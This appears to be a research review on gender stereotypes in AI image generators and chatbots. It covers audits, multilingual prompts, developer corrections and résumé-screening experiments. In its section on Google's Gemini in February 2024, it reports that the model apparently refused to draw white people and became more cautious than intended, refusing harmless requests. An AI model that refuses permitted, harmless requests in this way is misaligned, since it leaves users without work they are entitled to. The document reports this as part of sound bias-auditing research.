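Auditors have continued to examine how image generators depict women and men, as well as how often they do so. *The Digital Mirror* compared 602 hand-coded pictures of workers generated by DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. About 73% of the women smiled, compared with 30% of the men. Signs of ageing, such as wrinkles or grey hair, appeared in 16% of the women and 30% of the men. Only 4 of the 192 women had greying hair.

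The jobs could explain part of this difference, because women appeared more often in service and care work, where workers of either gender may smile more. The researchers therefore looked separately at jobs in which most workers are women. Men smiled more in these jobs, but women still smiled more often than men. In Ideogram's pictures, 82% of women and 50% of men smiled. In DALL-E 3's, 72% of women and 40% of men did.

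The images followed a similar pattern by status when the prompts asked for a professor or a student in one of 11 subjects. Women made up 30% of the professors Ideogram drew but 55% of the students. DALL-E 3 drew one woman among 43 professors and one among 43 students.

These comparisons still involve different people in different scenes. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter test that stated the gender in the prompt. For example, the researchers asked for "a realistic photograph of a woman working as" an engineer, then repeated the request with "man" and the same random noise. The auditor also knows the intended gender without inferring it from a face.

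The team had a vision-language model describe each picture's activity, gaze, posture, clothing and objects so that they didn't have to decide in advance what to look for. They told the model to write "the person" and never to guess gender. They turned the descriptions into a fixed list of features before comparing women with men, then checked every picture for every feature.

For each feature, such as "looks at the camera", the gap is its frequency among the women minus its frequency among the men. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with work, so the team subtracted the gap from pictures in which the prompt named no job:

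$$\text{job-specific gap}=\text{gap with the job}-\text{gap without a job}$$

Suppose 60% of female engineers and 20% of male engineers look at the camera, a gap of 40 points. If the gap is 10 points when the prompt doesn't name a job, the word "engineer" accounts for the other 30.

All four models tended to show men doing the job and women posing. A male engineer worked at a machine and a male vet examined a dog, while women in the same jobs smiled or posed for the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger in jobs where women are rare. The better a job paid, the younger the women looked compared with the men.

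Newer models were not better at this either. On a scale where zero means that the generator depicts women and men alike, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.42 and the later Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.61. The later model drew the requested gender every time, but the rest of the picture still reflected the stereotype. By comparison, DALL-E 2 drew the wrong gender in 5% of pictures when Naik and Nushi specified one in 2023.

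*The Digital Mirror* found no clear gender difference in where people looked, which seems to conflict with these results. But it tested different models and compared women and men who often had different jobs, and such a comparison can hide a difference that matched pairs would reveal.

Chakraborty and colleagues traced the problem to the way these models build a picture. The models begin with noise and refine it in steps, and the first steps largely settle the layout, including the person's pose. Changing the gender word after those steps often came too late, and in the worst case only about half of the pictures showed the requested gender.

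The team therefore had the generator use the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman" in the first steps, and then follow only the user's request. This change reduced the difference in pose, activity, gaze and objects by 79% to 97% and required about 20% more computation. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

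## How language, wording and developers' corrections change the result

A single added word can change an image generator's output, as "beautiful" did in the hospital portraits. Wording also affects text models. When Gadhia and colleagues described a worker as having a university degree, the odds that OLMo 3 would make the worker a woman doubled. In their regression, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised those odds by a factor of about 2.6, nearly as much as all the training after the model's initial stage did.

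A stereotype score therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the language, the settings and any correction the developer has added between the user and the model.

### The same job in nine languages

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, 2025) tested whether image generators depict a job the same way when prompted in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They wrote more than 3,600 prompts about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious", and ran them on five multilingual models, though not every model handled all nine languages. They generated 100 pictures per prompt and report a total of more than 1.8 million.

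Translation makes such a comparison difficult. The English word "doctor" is gender-neutral, but German has the masculine "Doktor" and the feminine "Doktorin". German, like French, defaults to the masculine form when the doctor's gender is unknown, and a model may interpret that form as referring to a man. The team therefore wrote several versions of each prompt, and native speakers corrected the machine translations.

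| Type of prompt | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Job title, masculine where the language has a choice | "an accountant" | All nine |
| Neutral description | "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" | All nine |
| Feminine job title | "Doktorin" | Arabic, French, German, Italian, Spanish |
| Gender star, which joins both forms | "Jurist\*in" (lawyer) | German |

FairFace, the labelling program that Klassert and colleagues also used, judged the gender of each face. Like them, the team averaged the distance between the share of women, $P_i$, and an even split over all $N$ prompts:

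$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|P_i-0.5\right|$$

This mean absolute deviation runs from 0 to 0.5. A generator that assigned gender by coin flip would score about 0.04 with 100 pictures per prompt. Friedrich and colleagues simulated a more lenient random baseline, which works out at about 0.08, and still found clear bias in the languages the models support. When they averaged the signed deviations instead, opposite deviations cancelled out and the result was close to zero.

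The amount of bias varied between languages, but the variation did not match differences in their grammar. Switching from French to Spanish substantially increased the bias of one model, MultiFusion, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. This is good evidence that grammar alone does not determine the amount of bias. The Technical University of Munich's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), a press release about the study, presents the increase as a general result, but the paper reports it only for MultiFusion, so it is no evidence that Spanish prompts are worse in general.

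A low bias score can also be misleading if the model didn't understand the prompts. MultiFusion produced some pictures from Arabic and Japanese prompts, although it doesn't officially support either language. Its scores in those languages were close to random, but many of the pictures also had nearly random content, and it sometimes needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 visible faces. The language models tested in EuroGEST also tended to show weaker stereotypes in languages they didn't officially support. Auditors who compare languages should therefore check comprehension before treating a low score as evidence of fairness.

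### What neutral wording costs

Replacing the job title with a neutral description reduced the bias in most languages but did not remove it. For AltDiffusion, titles and descriptions gave significantly different scores in eight of nine languages. For MultiFusion, the scores differed significantly in three of the five languages it supports, but not in English or Spanish.

The descriptions also made the pictures match the request significantly less well in every language tested for these two models. The team measured the match with CLIP, a program that converts texts and pictures into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. The models also needed more attempts to produce 100 pictures with a visible face. Length may be part of the problem, since there is more for a generator to get wrong in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" than in "an accountant". The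 description is also less specific, because it fits a financial adviser as well.

The German gender star keeps the prompt short. It reduced bias with only a small loss in how well the pictures matched the prompt, but it mainly shifted them from male to female. "Jurist\*in" could turn a male lawyer into a female one, while jobs that the model already drew as female stayed female or became more so. Friedrich and colleagues suspect this happens because of how these models split words into fragments. "Jurist\*in" becomes the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending "in". The star is rare in training data and probably has little effect, so the model processes something close to the feminine "Juristin".

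Explicitly feminine job titles produced women almost every time, so the models can follow a clear instruction about gender. They have difficulty producing a balanced result when the instruction leaves gender open.

These results may not carry over to commercial generators, because closed systems may translate the user's prompt before drawing the image. The team estimated that testing DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 would cost more than $30,000.

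### Asking for diversity

A user can also ask for diversity directly. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested this with five roles and five image models. They compared neutral prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with the same prompts plus an instruction that included the words "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". Each model made ten pictures per role and prompt, and people labelled the pictures. The table shows the percentage of women without and with the instruction.

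| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 30 → 29 | 70 → 60 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

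In some cases, the instruction worked as intended. The share of women rose from zero to 43% among FLUX.1-dev's software engineers and from zero to 60% among Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's CEOs. In other cases, such as Grok-2's athletes, it had almost no effect. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers changed from all men to all women.

The "diversity" instruction raised the average share of women across the 25 combinations of model and role from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed (37.0 points without the instruction and 36.6 with it). The number of combinations showing only men fell from eight to none, while the number showing only women rose from seven to 13. The models mostly responded to the instruction by drawing more women, including in roles where women were already the majority, and Imagen 4's images of nurses were the only clear exception.

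The wording of the instruction may have contributed. It calls for diversity across a batch, but the paper's sample code requests one picture at a time. A generator that draws each picture without information about the others can't deliberately balance the batch, so if it responds to the instruction by drawing a woman, it will probably do so every time.

Ten pictures are enough to detect only large changes. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 28% when none of the ten pictures shows a woman and 72% to 100% when all ten do, so the change in Grok-2's CEOs is unlikely to be chance. A change from 70% to 60% could easily be chance. Some percentages are based on even fewer pictures, because Raza and colleagues left out people whose ethnicity was not Asian, Black or white.

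### Correcting the model through training

Developers have more options than users. They can change the texts or pictures a model learns from, train the model further, or alter a prompt before the model receives it.

Changing the training data might reduce stereotypes, because a model's output tends to follow that data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3 whose developers also published its training texts. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were under-represented in the texts compared with US labour statistics, and slightly more under-represented in the output of the base model, the version before any further training. The study found a correlation,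 but the team did not retrain the model on more balanced texts, so it remains unclear how much that would help.

Further training, or post-training, turns a base model into a usable assistant. In OLMo 3, it has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from about 2.1 million examples of requests and responses. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

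Gadhia and colleagues tested the model after every stage, using 15 occupations and 9,600 stories in which the model had to choose the worker's gender. The last column converts their odds ratios into shares for a job in which the base model makes half the workers women.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female worker relative to the base model | 95% interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
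| Base model | 1 | | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The estimated share of women rose at every stage, and by far the most during supervised fine-tuning. The smaller increases after fine-tuning are uncertain because the intervals for the three later versions overlap widely. Some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may come from a change of prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received the opening of a text to continue, while the later versions received a request for a story.

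This mostly increased the bias relative to labour statistics, because the base model already overrepresented women. Large differences between jobs remained. Across all versions, the odds that a worker was female were more than 1,000 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

Post-training also raised the share of women in OLMo 7B's output, but Thaler and colleagues viewed the change more favourably. The base model had under-represented women, so the increase brought their share closer to that in the workforce. The two teams' prompts may explain part of the difference between the base models. Thaler and colleagues used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", while Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details, such as gender. Whether post-training reduces bias therefore depends on the share of women in the base model's output, which may itself depend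 on the prompt.

Developers also can't predict the result just by counting words in the fine-tuning data. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, yet the model's output included more female workers after fine-tuning. Gadhia and colleagues did not find the cause.

### Hidden instructions and rewritten prompts

Changing the prompt behind the scenes costs less than retraining the model. Many recent image generators use a language model to interpret the user's prompt, and the developer gives that language model hidden instructions, for example to add details about colour or position. These instructions can correct for stereotypes, but they can also introduce new ones.

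In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that use a language model in this way with four that don't. The generators with a language model matched prompts more closely but showed more demographic bias. To find out why, the team converted the language model's internal version of gender-neutral job prompts back into words. Gendered words often appeared, but became much rarer when the team removed the hidden instructions. The demographic details in the recovered text agreed with those in the picture 64% of the time.

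The team then tried several corrections on two of the generators. The table shows the results for prompts that named only a job. The score combines gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1.

| Correction | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (default instructions) | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Hidden instructions removed | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
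| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Fairness instruction adapted to each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed fairness instruction made both generators, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, slightly more biased. It worked better to have a language model adapt the instruction to each prompt. The model looks for stereotypes the prompt might trigger and writes an instruction to avoid them while keeping whatever the user specified. For example, a "female data engineer" stays female, but her age and ethnicity can vary. In a test on all types of prompt, this lowered the bias score for gender alone from 0.925 to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 for SANA1.5. Both generators were still far from showing equal shares of each gender.

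Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect, perhaps because the new wording did not mention gender. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which can vary the background without changing who the doctor is. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) describes the same problem in DALL-E, Midjourney and Stability AI's generator. Rewritten job prompts produced more varied settings, but biases in the identities of the people shown remained, and the pictures often became more generic.

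DALL-E 3 also receives prompts that have been rewritten out of the user's sight, so the "neutral" prompts in Raza and colleagues' test may not have been neutral when they reached the model. This could help explain why 70% of the CEOs in the resulting images were women, even though the original prompts didn't ask for diversity.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of such a correction concerned ethnicity more than gender. In early February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate pictures of people. Users soon shared historically false images, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini appeared to refuse to draw white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google paused the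 generation of all pictures of people on 22 February.

A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range would clearly be wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning worked through training, hidden instructions or both.

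Later that year, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same kind of error in other generators. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched the feature off. They asked for pictures of people who took part in historical events and compared the faces with information from Wikipedia. In 78% of cases, DALL-E 3 was right about which genders were present. Accuracy fell to 70% when the prompt added that anyone could have had the role regardless of gender. It rose to 79% when a language model also looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt.

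### Should developers correct the output?

The argument for correction is that leaving a model alone does not make it neutral or accurate. When a user asks for a picture of a software engineer without specifying a gender, the model's output determines it, and in Raza and colleagues' test, four of the five models drew only men. Women are about 20% of US software developers, so including some would make such pictures more realistic. Developers have also already shaped the output through their choice of data, post-training and hidden instructions, so leaving a known skew uncorrected is also a choice.

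Critics can object that a correction replaces the user's request with the developer's view of how society should look, without the user seeing it. The dispute over whether to aim for equal shares or match labour statistics strengthens this objection, because any correction needs a target and users may not share the developer's. A correction may also improve the cases that auditors usually test but leave the association in place elsewhere, as the pictures of two people in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* suggest.

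The Gemini pictures are a strong argument against applying one correction to every prompt, but a weak one against correcting prompts that leave gender open. A prompt such as "a CEO in an office" involves no historical fact that a correction could get wrong. Users can also still choose the gender as long as explicit requests work, as they did with the feminine job titles in Friedrich and colleagues' test. Prompts such as "a surgeon in 1900" are harder because they don't mention gender, but the setting makes some answers much more likely. A correction for these prompts needs information about the setting, which a fixed instruction to "ensure diversity" does not provide.

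## When the gender is given: career advice and job applications

Many requests reveal a gender. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a CV usually pastes in a name, and someone who asks what salary to request may mention being a woman. The model doesn't have to choose a gender in these cases, but an auditor can test whether it answers the same question differently for women and men.

Auditors usually use a paired design, sending two prompts that differ only in gender and comparing the answers. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs of prompts asking ChatGPT to recommend an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery, changing only the applicant's name and pronouns within each pair. They then used word-counting software to compare the two sets of letters.

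These tests are closer to ordinary use than asking a model to invent a surgeon, because people ask chatbots for recommendation letters, CVs and career advice, and may act on the result. But the applicants are still imaginary, and real women and men may ask different questions and describe themselves differently, which the paired design deliberately excludes.

### Reading a pair of answers

An auditor needs many pairs because the answers to a single prompt vary from run to run. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

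With yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. If a model accepts only the man in $b$ pairs and only the woman in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in total, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models in this way. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so changing the gender made no difference to the decision in about 95% of them.

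Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error was about 0.2 percentage points. It would have been about 0.6 points if the researchers had compared 48,000 men with 48,000 women who had unrelated CVs and the model had accepted half of all the candidates, because differences between the CVs would have added noise.

Written answers give an auditor more to compare, and so more chances to find a difference by accident. Mao and colleagues compared 32 measures of language. Even if ChatGPT had treated women and men identically, we would expect one or two of these to pass the usual 5% threshold for significance.

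The auditor also has to decide how to signal gender. A statement such as "the candidate is a woman" is unambiguous but rare in a CV. A name is more natural, but it can suggest an age, an ethnicity or a social class. Writing style can reveal gender without stating it, but changing the style changes more than the writer's apparent gender.

### Advice on careers and pay

A paired test can miss a bias that affects both answers equally. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined the occupations that a language model recommended to women and men in career essays. With a prompt designed to produce bias, the model recommended a typically female occupation in 93.5% of the essays about women and a typically male one in none. With a neutral prompt, it recommended typically male occupations in 67.5% of the essays about each gender and almost never recommended typically female ones.

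The gap under the neutral prompt is zero, so by the paired measure the model treated women and men alike. But it hardly ever suggested nursing or primary teaching to anyone. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the recommendations with an outside benchmark, such as the mix of jobs in the economy.

A model can also suggest the same jobs to women and men while describing them differently. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 simulated Italian graduates under 35. The job titles were similar for both genders, but the adjectives followed gendered patterns. The similar titles are weak evidence of equal treatment, because a test with 24 profiles could detect only a large difference.

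A Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, covered by Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), found that the same job candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender. The pay gap in the résumé experiment described below was much smaller on average, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the request.

In some cases the user doesn't mention gender. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. If a woman uses such a chatbot to draft messages at work, colleagues may see her as less professional.

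This kind of difference may arise because the model associates the style with women, or because it matches the tone of the message, as people often do. An auditor could separate the two explanations by keeping the message the same and stating that the writer is a woman or a man. If only the style of the message affected the reply, stereotypes about women would be a less likely cause. A simpler reply is also not always worse, since many workplace messages benefit from plain language.

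### A résumé experiment with six models

The most detailed test of job applications is *Automating Inequality?*, which a team at Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. The team used language models both to write résumés and to screen them, as can happen when applicants and employers both use AI. An article on a Russian technology news site, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), lists the six models as Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

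The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per occupation from each model. The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts, so the female and male applicants did not differ systematically in any other way. The project's public registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), was filed in advance and describes three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or not told the gender. It names two main outcomes, gender differences in the résumés and in how often they pass screening. Naming the outcomes beforehand makes it harder for researchers to select only the most striking results.

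When writing résumés, the models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which, as Antipov points out, rarely lead to promotion. To measure how different the résumés were overall, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess the assigned gender from the remaining text. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) gives its accuracy as 81%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing with equal numbers of women and men.

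High accuracy shows that the texts differ, but not that the differences are stereotyped or harmful. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) ran a similar test on German résumés written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Gender remained easy to recover after anonymisation, with 67% accuracy even for a small Qwen model whose résumés revealed less about gender than the others. But one of the most reliable clues was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which pointed to a woman in résumés from all three model families. In Gemini's résumés, "Profi" (a professional) pointed to a man. The researchers also compared the résumés with standard lists of words about agency and communion, and found no consistent gender pattern across the models.

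An employer might not notice or care whether an applicant is a "Fachkraft" or a "Profi". The helpfulness and extra duties in the PNAS résumés are more concerning because they could affect how the employer judges the applicant. The auditor has to test the screening stage to find out whether such wording matters.

If a screening model gives men's résumés a higher average score, it may be reacting to the words "male" and "female", or to differences that the writing model introduced. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked how models scored the same document with a different gender attached. The invented scores below show how this works.

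| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79.0 | 77.5 |

In each row the document stays the same, so the difference of 1.5 points comes from the label. In each column the label stays the same, so the difference of 1 point comes from the wording. A woman who uses AI to write her résumé and then applies to an employer who uses AI to screen it faces both. If $S$ is the score, with the gender used in writing first and the gender shown in screening second, her total disadvantage is

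$$S_{MM}-S_{WW}=(S_{MM}-S_{MW})+(S_{MW}-S_{WW})=1.5+1.0=2.5$$

In the experiment, both the gender label and the wording affected the scores. Hiding the label from the screening model would remove the first effect, but the second would need a different remedy because the wording would remain in the text.

### Small gaps in opposite directions

Averaged over all 98 occupations, the gender gap in screening scores was close to zero because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they are at most 10% of workers, and higher by about the same amount where they are more than 80%. Averaging can hide errors in image audits in the same way.

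The pattern looks more like a stereotype about who belongs in a job than a general preference for men. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico using over 14,000 artificial CVs in six occupational categories, changing only the name and the reported gender. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's in jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's in nursing and primary teaching.

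Even a 2.7% gap can matter, because employers often use scores to decide which applicants to consider. In the PNAS team's simulation of this screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

The effect of a small gap depends on how close together the scores are and where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose men's scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass. If women's scores follow the same curve but are 0.12 standard deviations lower, about 45.2% of women pass, a difference of 4.8 points. With a stricter cut-off that only 10% of men pass, about 8% of women would. The difference falls to 2 points, but women's chances are now about a fifth lower than men's, rather than a tenth. Readers can therefore tell little about the relative disadvantage from a gap in percentage points unless the report also gives the share who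 pass.

The models also recommended lower pay for women. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the average difference was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. It reached about $186 in occupations where the actual pay gap is especially large. In the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues, however, there was little or no gap between the median salaries the models assigned to women and men in the same job. A model that assigns equal salaries to imaginary workers may therefore still recommend lower pay for female applicants, although the two audits used different models and prompts.

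Signalling gender with a name instead of a statement changed some results. Five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended more for them. An audit of GPT 5.4 could therefore report a disadvantage for either gender, depending on whether the prompts used a name or a statement.

### What reduced the gaps

Details of the applicant's education and experience made the résumés for women and men more alike, probably because they left the model less to invent. They did not remove the bias in screening. Asking the models for gender neutrality changed little, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, over seven times the 2.7% gap this was supposed to close.

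In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), outside expert Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says this result is important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions. He also argues that auditors should examine hiring systems occupation by occupation.

An earlier seminar abstract from the project, also titled *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), reported that leading models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The 2026 results show a disadvantage for women in male-dominated jobs but not a general one. The final study used newer models, which may explain the change.

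### Younger women with less experience

When a model has to invent the facts in a résumé, such as dates and previous jobs, it can also make one applicant look more qualified than another. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate résumés and found that it made women younger and less experienced than men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes this as part of a wider pattern in the online images, videos and text that AI models learn from.

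The team also tested whether such images influence people. Participants who uploaded pictures of women in an occupation, such as mathematicians or art teachers, estimated the average age of its workers to be two years lower than a control group did after uploading random pictures. Those who uploaded pictures of men estimated it to be more than half a year higher than the control group did.

The age difference in the résumés could matter more to an employer than a few extra words about teamwork, since experience is a normal reason to prefer an applicant. A screening model could then rank the man higher without reacting to gender. But the result applies mainly to résumés that ChatGPT makes up. If a user supplies a full work history, ChatGPT has much less opportunity to invent a shorter career, and the user would probably notice if it did.

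### Audits in which women come out ahead

Many other hiring audits have found a general advantage for women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 13 models that favoured men. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women when rating applicants.

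Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports the opposite. It covers 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Men's names had an advantage in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in three (11.1%), while the other ten (37%) showed no difference. These figures don't measure how large the preferences were.

The results conflict partly because the studies tested different types of system. The Brookings tests examined retrieval, in which software searches a collection of résumés for those that best match a job description. The audits that favoured women mostly asked a chatbot-style model for a rating or a decision. Gaebler and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that the advantage for women comes from post-training meant to correct bias. This would fit Gadhia and colleagues' finding that a larger share of the workers in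 OLMo 3's stories were women after post-training.

An audit's result also depends on which occupations it includes. Suppose a model puts women 2.7% behind men in male-dominated jobs and 2.7% ahead in female-dominated ones. If three quarters of the jobs in an audit are female-dominated, the audit finds an average advantage for women of 1.35%. If three quarters are male-dominated, it finds a disadvantage of the same size. Carrasco Farré thinks such offsetting effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They probably explain some of the contradictions, but audits have also found different results for different models on the same occupations, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did.

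Audits also differ in where the résumés come from. If the auditor uses the same résumé for both genders, any gap must come from the name or label. This isolates screening but leaves out anything a writing model might have added. A screening model could slightly favour women when the résumés are identical, yet women who used AI to write theirs could still do worse. The PNAS study is better suited to measuring the combined effect of AI writing and screening, while tests with fixed résumés are better suited to applicants who write their own.

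### Choosing one of two candidates

In some audits, the model must choose between a woman and a man instead of rating them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs with male and female names. The models tended to choose the women, but the women's advantage was negligible when the models rated the CVs one at a time.

Both results can be true of the same model. If it rated every woman 8.1 and every man 8.0, the average difference would be trivial, but if it always chose the candidate with the higher score, it would choose the woman every time. Forced choices can reveal a slight preference, but they exaggerate its importance for an employer who scores candidates separately. For an employer who asks a model to pick the better of two similar candidates, the forced-choice results are more relevant than the separate scores.

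The order of the candidates can have a much larger effect than their gender. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs, but chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8%. If women and men appeared equally often in both positions, a woman would have won about 98% of the time in the favoured position and a man about 88%, compared with 12% and 2% in the other position.

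An auditor who always put the man in the favoured position would therefore report an overwhelming preference for men, and one who always put the woman there would report an even stronger preference for women. Presenting each pair in both orders removes this error from the average, but an individual applicant's chances still depend mostly on position.

Balancing the order of the candidates can also make a model look fair when it has hardly compared them. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* asked three models to assign a female or a male nurse to each of 24 tasks. The nurses were equally qualified, and each was Candidate A half of the time. The models chose Candidate A in all 288 cases, so men received exactly 50% of the technical tasks and 50% of those involving communication or teaching. In 285 cases,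 the models had given both nurses the same suitability score, so the label or the order apparently broke the tie.

The same models did respond to gender in another part of the test. When the patient in six tasks involving intimate care was changed from a woman to a man, the models switched from a female nurse to a male one 57 times and never the reverse. This may reflect an assumption about patients' wishes more than a stereotype about nurses' abilities. The even split in the first part could not have revealed this pattern.

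*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, attributes some of the confusion about bias in hiring to researchers who try only one set-up and don't check whether their method could detect a bias. One way to check is to include pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. If the model gives both candidates the same score or chooses Candidate A regardless of qualifications, the absence of a gender gap in the other pairs is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

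## Tests by trade unions, campaign groups and companies

Most of the audits described so far come from universities and research groups, but many employees are more likely to hear about gender stereotypes in AI from a union leaflet or a news story. In February 2026, a leaflet from the Spanish trade union confederation CCOO cited a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. When asked about professions, the chatbots tended to link prestigious jobs with men and support or care roles with women.

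There seems to be no published account of who ran this test, how they worded the questions, how many answers they collected or how they classified them. Without the numbers, "tended to" could mean 55% of answers or 95%.

The wording of the prompt matters even more because larger audits have had conflicting results. If the testers asked for a story about a doctor, a stereotyped result would be surprising, because chatbots tend to make the doctors in their stories women. If they put a manager and an assistant in the same sentence, as Giachino and colleagues did, a stereotyped result would be expected. If they asked whether most engineers are men or women, "men" would accurately describe the workforce in many countries.

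Spanish grammar also makes the results harder to interpret. A question about "un médico" (a male doctor, or a doctor in general) and "una enfermera" (a female nurse) already contains the stereotype, so a chatbot that keeps the same genders in its answer has not added one. If the testers used masculine titles throughout, a surplus of men in the answers could simply reflect the grammar, but women in the care roles would be good evidence of a stereotype, because the chatbots would have had to change the gender used in the question.

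### Evidence that unions pass on

Tests that a union designed, ran and published itself are hard to find. Unions more often pass on results from other organisations. For example, the French union federation Solidaires bases much of its case about generative AI in its February 2026 note, *L'intelligence artificielle, vecteur de discriminations*, on a 2024 study by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

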